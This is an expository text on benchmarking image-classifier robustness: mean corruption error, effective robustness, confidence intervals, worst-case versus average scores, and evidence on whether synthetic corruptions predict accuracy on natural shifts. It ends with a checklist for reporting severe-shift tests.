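Dividing by AlexNet's error rates keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the mean corruption error (mCE). According to "Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations", any baseline will do, but the choice can change which classifier scores better. In an invented example, AlexNet's error rate is 30% under brightness changes and 80% under glass blur. One classifier has error rates of 15% and 60%, and another has 21% and 52%. The second has the lower average error rate (36.5% against 37.5%), but the first has the lower (better)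 mCE over these two corruptions (62.5 against 67.5), because dividing by AlexNet's lower error rate on brightness makes each error there count for more.

Researchers don't all use the same baseline. *CLIP-RD* (2026) reports a "relative mCE" in which an earlier training method scores 1.00. Hendrycks and Dietterich use the same term for a score that counts only the extra errors that corruption causes. Figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same baseline and formula.

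Classifiers with higher clean accuracy usually do better under shift as well. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a score that allows for this. Effective robustness is a classifier's accuracy under shift beyond what its clean accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(A_0(f)\big)$$

The function $\beta$ comes from a line fitted to many ordinary classifiers. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it as

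$$\beta(x) = \text{expit}\big(w\,\text{logit}(x) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

where expit is the inverse of logit, and $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the line. On the logit scale, going from 90% to 95% is a larger step than going from 50% to 55%.

In an example from Taori and colleagues, one classifier falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another from 90% to 76%. Suppose the fitted line has $w = 1$ and $b = -0.8$. It predicts 64.3% for the first classifier and 80.2% for the second, so their effective robustness is $+10.7$ and $-4.2$ points. The second classifier is still slightly more accurate under the shift, which may be all that matters to someone choosing between them.

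A change in training can also raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy both with and without the shift. Taori's group therefore reports relative robustness, which is how much the change in training raises accuracy under shift. On a test of small differences between video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average relative robustness of $-8.5$ points, so ordinary training was the better choice.

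### Which clean images set the prediction

Effective robustness depends on which clean images the tester uses. Shi and colleagues compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC networks generally seemed more robust when the clean test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet networks mostly seemed more robust when it was held-out YFCC images. A network tends to do worse on a clean test that doesn't match its training data, which lowers its predicted accuracy under shift and makes its actual accuracy look high by comparison.

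One method predicts accuracy under shift from accuracy on two clean tests, one for each kind of training data. Averaged over four natural test sets, networks trained on 15 million LAION images had an effective robustness of 6.0 points when ImageNet was the only clean test and 0.0 when both were used.

Training on LAION may still help with sketches. A network that has learned from LAION's drawings probably already scores higher on a clean test made from LAION. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* is consistent with this reading, since its CLIP model trained without drawings came much closer to ImageNet-trained networks in effective robustness on sketches. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out the size of the training set as the cause by showing that changing the size alone left effective robustness the same.

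The two-test method requires knowing what every model was trained on, so it can't be applied to a commercial model whose developer keeps the training data secret.

### Two classifiers with the same average

In this invented example, two classifiers both score 90% on the original images. The first one's accuracy declines steadily as the shift gets stronger, while the second's hardly changes until level 4.

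| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady classifier | 82% | 74% | 66% | 58% | 50% | 66% |
| Collapsing classifier | 89% | 88% | 87% | 36% | 30% | 66% |

The two classifiers get the same result on all four scores. Both have an average accuracy of 66% and a drop of 24 points. Their errors add up to the same total, so dividing by AlexNet's total gives the same corruption error. Effective robustness is also the same, because it depends only on clean accuracy and average accuracy.

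The two classifiers differ in their lowest accuracy at any level, which is 50% for the steady one and 30% for the collapsing one. They also differ in their largest drop between neighbouring levels, which is 8 points for the steady one and 51 for the collapsing one. A histogram of failure points would also show the collapse.

Which classifier is better depends on the images it will be used on. If 30% of images come from each of levels 1 to 3 and 5% from each of levels 4 and 5, the steady classifier gets 72% right and the collapsing one 82.5%. If half the images come from level 4 and half from level 5, the figures are 54% and 33%. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. Nobody knows those frequencies for ImageNet-C, so mCE weights every level equally.

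Accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) compares a classifier's answers on the original and altered versions of each image. If $h$ is the share of images that go from right to wrong and $r$ the share that go from wrong to right, the drop in accuracy is $h - r$. A drop of 5 points could mean that 5% of the answers became wrong and none became right, or that 15% became wrong and 10% became right, which would make the classifier much less predictable.

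A shift can also lower a classifier's confidence in a correct answer without changing the answer. That matters if a system passes low-confidence images to a person, because the shift then creates extra work even when accuracy stays the same.

### How much of a difference is chance

A test with $n$ independent images measures an accuracy $A$ with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

For a classifier that scores 70% on 3,000 images, the standard error is 0.84 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 1.6 points either way. For the difference between two such classifiers, the interval would be 2.3 points either way if each were scored on its own sample of images.

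Testing both on the same images is more precise, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose the first classifier alone is right on 6% of the images and the second alone on 4%. The difference is 2 points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 + 0.04 - (0.06 - 0.04)^2}{3{,}000}} \approx 0.58 \text{ points}$$

The interval now runs from 0.9 to 3.1 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

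These calculations assume 3,000 different source images. If the test instead uses 600 photographs at five levels each, the classifier will tend to get the five versions of a photograph right or wrong together. In the extreme case, the test is no more precise than one with 600 images, and the interval for a score of 70% widens from ±1.6 to ±3.7 points.

Scores for individual settings are even less certain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, used 160 rendered images per setting. DINOv2-L scored 43.8% on objects shown from the front and 18.1% on objects shown from above, a gap far too large to be chance. But changing an object's normal material to wood lowered the score only from 43.8% to 41.9%, which could be chance because each score has a margin of error of almost 8 points.

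### Averages and worst cases

An average over shifts depends on which shifts the tester included. Three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are kinds of noise. A training method that raises accuracy under each kind of noise by 20 points and changes nothing else would raise the average by 4 points. If the test had only one kind of noise and the same 12 other corruptions, the gain would be about 1.5 points.

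Changing the settings of one kind of shift can change how classifiers rank. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared two versions of MetaCLIP, a CLIP-style model, trained on different data. Two particular mask patterns drawn over the images reversed their ranking.

Average accuracy across shifts is appropriate if the tester knows roughly how often each condition will occur and can weight the average accordingly. Accuracy on the worst shift is the better figure when nobody can predict which condition the classifier will meet, or when failure in one condition, such as fog for a driving system, would be unacceptable however well the classifier did in the others.

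*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street photograph. A network's score on the worst of 15 corruptions predicted its performance in real bad weather and at night slightly better than its average score across all 15 did. The two scores were closely correlated, so the choice between them made little difference in this study.

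The worst score has two weaknesses. If one corruption makes the objects unrecognisable, that corruption determines every classifier's worst score, so the label checks matter most for the hardest shift. The lowest of many measurements also tends to be too low by chance. If a classifier's true accuracy is 70% on each of 15 shifts and the test has 200 images per shift, the lowest measured score will be about 64% on average. The tester can avoid this bias by finding the worst shift with half of the images and measuring accuracy on it with the other half.

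### The objection from natural shifts

The main objection to synthetic tests is that doing well on them may not help with real photographs. Taori's group tested this in 2020 on 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers included 78 with ordinary training, 86 that researchers had designed or trained to be robust, and 30 trained on much more data. The synthetic shifts were 38 corruptions, changes of artistic style and adversarial perturbations.

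The seven natural shifts used only unmodified images. They included ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. For classifiers without ordinary training, the researchers compared robustness on synthetic shifts with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was $-0.05$ for adversarial perturbations and 0.24 for corruptions, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation between classifiers.

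The results were similar for the other natural shifts. Most methods for improving robustness didn't help. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even that helped only a little. On ImageNetV2, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points at best.

This was strong evidence against treating an average over corruptions as a measure of general robustness. It was weaker evidence about severe shifts, because ImageNetV2 is deliberately similar to ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, so some training on synthetic changes did improve robustness to a large natural shift. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, also predicted natural robustness better than others.

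*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) found three web-trained models, CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC, that kept over 90% of their clean accuracy on natural shifts. No model with results on artificial shifts kept that much, and CLIP kept 68%. The study had no artificial-shift results for ALIGN or BASIC. Its natural shifts also included sketches, which are common on the web.

### Later evidence on web-trained models

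The most direct recent evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who tested 44 classifiers in 2026, 35 of them trained on captioned images, mostly from the web. The real shifts came from photographing ImageNet pictures, shown on a screen or printed on paper, under different lighting and camera settings. The synthetic shifts were nine familiar corruptions, including fog, blur and noise, each at two levels.

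The researchers predicted each classifier's accuracy on the rephotographed pictures, using a formula fitted to other families of classifiers. In mild conditions, predictions from clean accuracy alone were off by an average of 4.9 points for screens and 6.6 for prints. Adding accuracy and confidence on the corrupted images reduced these errors to 2.7 and 3.0 points. This is better evidence than a simple correlation because it shows that the synthetic test provides predictive information that clean accuracy does not.

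They also tried to predict which pictures would fail. For each picture that a classifier got right, they averaged the probability it gave to the correct label over the 18 corrupted copies. The 20% of pictures with the lowest averages included 67% of the later failures on screens and 45% of those on prints. The 20% with the lowest classifier confidence on the original pictures included 58% and 36%. For prints, using the stronger level of corruption identified 46% of the failures, and using the milder one identified 42%.

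In the most extreme conditions, the ranking was close to chance for prints and only slightly better for screens. The high failure rate in these conditions also limits any ranking. If 80% of pictures fail, selecting one picture in five can find at most a quarter of the failures. People hadn't yet checked whether the objects in the rephotographed pictures were still recognisable.

These results concern changes in lighting and image quality, which are close to what the corruptions imitate. They don't show that noise and blur predict accuracy on new objects or unusual poses. The rendered images in Leinberger's thesis look more promising for those. Across 28 model configurations, the rankings on two rendered tests had correlations of 0.83 and 0.94 with the ranking on ObjectNet, but 0.60 and 0.69 with clean ImageNet accuracy. However, the thesis didn't control for clean accuracy, so part of the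 agreement with ObjectNet may be because some models are better at everything.

The thesis also gives correlations with ImageNet-C, but these are doubtful because DINOv3-L scored 96.2% on the corrupted photographs and only 83.3% on clean ones. This probably happened because the classifier labelled each picture by finding similar ones in a reference collection, which may have contained the clean originals of the corrupted photographs.

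Agreement between synthetic and real scores also varies by condition. In Agnihotri and colleagues' study of street scenes, the average synthetic score had a correlation of 0.76 with the real one. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but 0.35 for fog, and synthetic brightness changes had a correlation of only 0.27 with performance at night. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.68, so a corruption's name is poor evidence that it represents the real condition. These networks had trained on street scenes for a task other than image classification, and the correlations didn't control for performance on clean images.

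Some improvements carry over to natural shifts. The method in *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), which adapts CLIP while it is in use, was tested on synthetic corruptions and also beat the strongest competing method by 0.7 to 1.7 points on four natural test sets. Dünkel and colleagues improved a ResNet-50's accuracy on real shifted photographs by adding their generated images to its training data, although this does not show whether scores on generated images predict accuracy on real ones.

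Other results support the objection. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that adversarially trained versions of CLIP did worse than the original in most tests of natural variation. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), several vision transformers ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts, though two of the training methods had only one run each. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that large pretrained models did well on controlled datasets but were often less effective on real-world ones.

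The 2020 warning still applies to adversarial robustness and to averages over unrelated corruptions. It is too strong for synthetic shifts that closely match the real condition, which Wei's group found improved prediction substantially.

### When a synthetic test is worth using

Defenders of synthetic tests can reply that the tests have uses besides predicting average accuracy on natural photographs. The tests can isolate the cause of a failure by changing one thing at a time, which natural test sets rarely do. They can also cover conditions too rare or dangerous to photograph in large numbers, such as a child crossing a motorway in a blizzard.

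This reply is stronger for failures than for successes. If people can recognise the object and the classifier can't, the tester has found a real weakness, even if nobody knows how often it will matter. A high score is weaker evidence because the real condition may differ from the synthetic one in a way that affects the classifier.

The tester should have real images of the intended condition, even if only a few hundred, before relying on a high score to approve a system. The tester can then run several classifiers on the real and synthetic images and check whether the synthetic scores predict accuracy on the real images better than clean accuracy does. This check should use classifiers that were not used to fit the prediction. Each condition needs its own check, since snow and fog gave very different results. Stammel and colleagues' altered X-rays passed a similar check against real shifted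 data.

This check is impossible for a condition that nobody has photographed. The nearest substitute is to validate the method on milder versions, such as light and moderate snow, and show that the generator reproduces the relevant effects as they get stronger. This substitute calls for caution because, in Wei's results, predictions that worked in mild conditions became much less useful in extreme ones. A synthetic test validated this way would justify rejecting a classifier or adding safeguards, but would not be enough on its own to approve one.

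### What to report

A report of a severe-shift test should state:

- the number of different source images and the number of altered versions of each
- the method and settings that produced the shift, with its measured strength at every level
- how people checked the labels, and how many images each filter removed
- whether each classifier trained on similar images, or that this is unknown
- which surrogate models helped to select the images, with their scores listed separately
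- accuracy on unshifted images from the same source or generator
- accuracy for every shift and level, with confidence intervals
- the worst shift, and the formula and baseline behind any summary score
- the real condition that the test represents, and any evidence that its scores predict accuracy there
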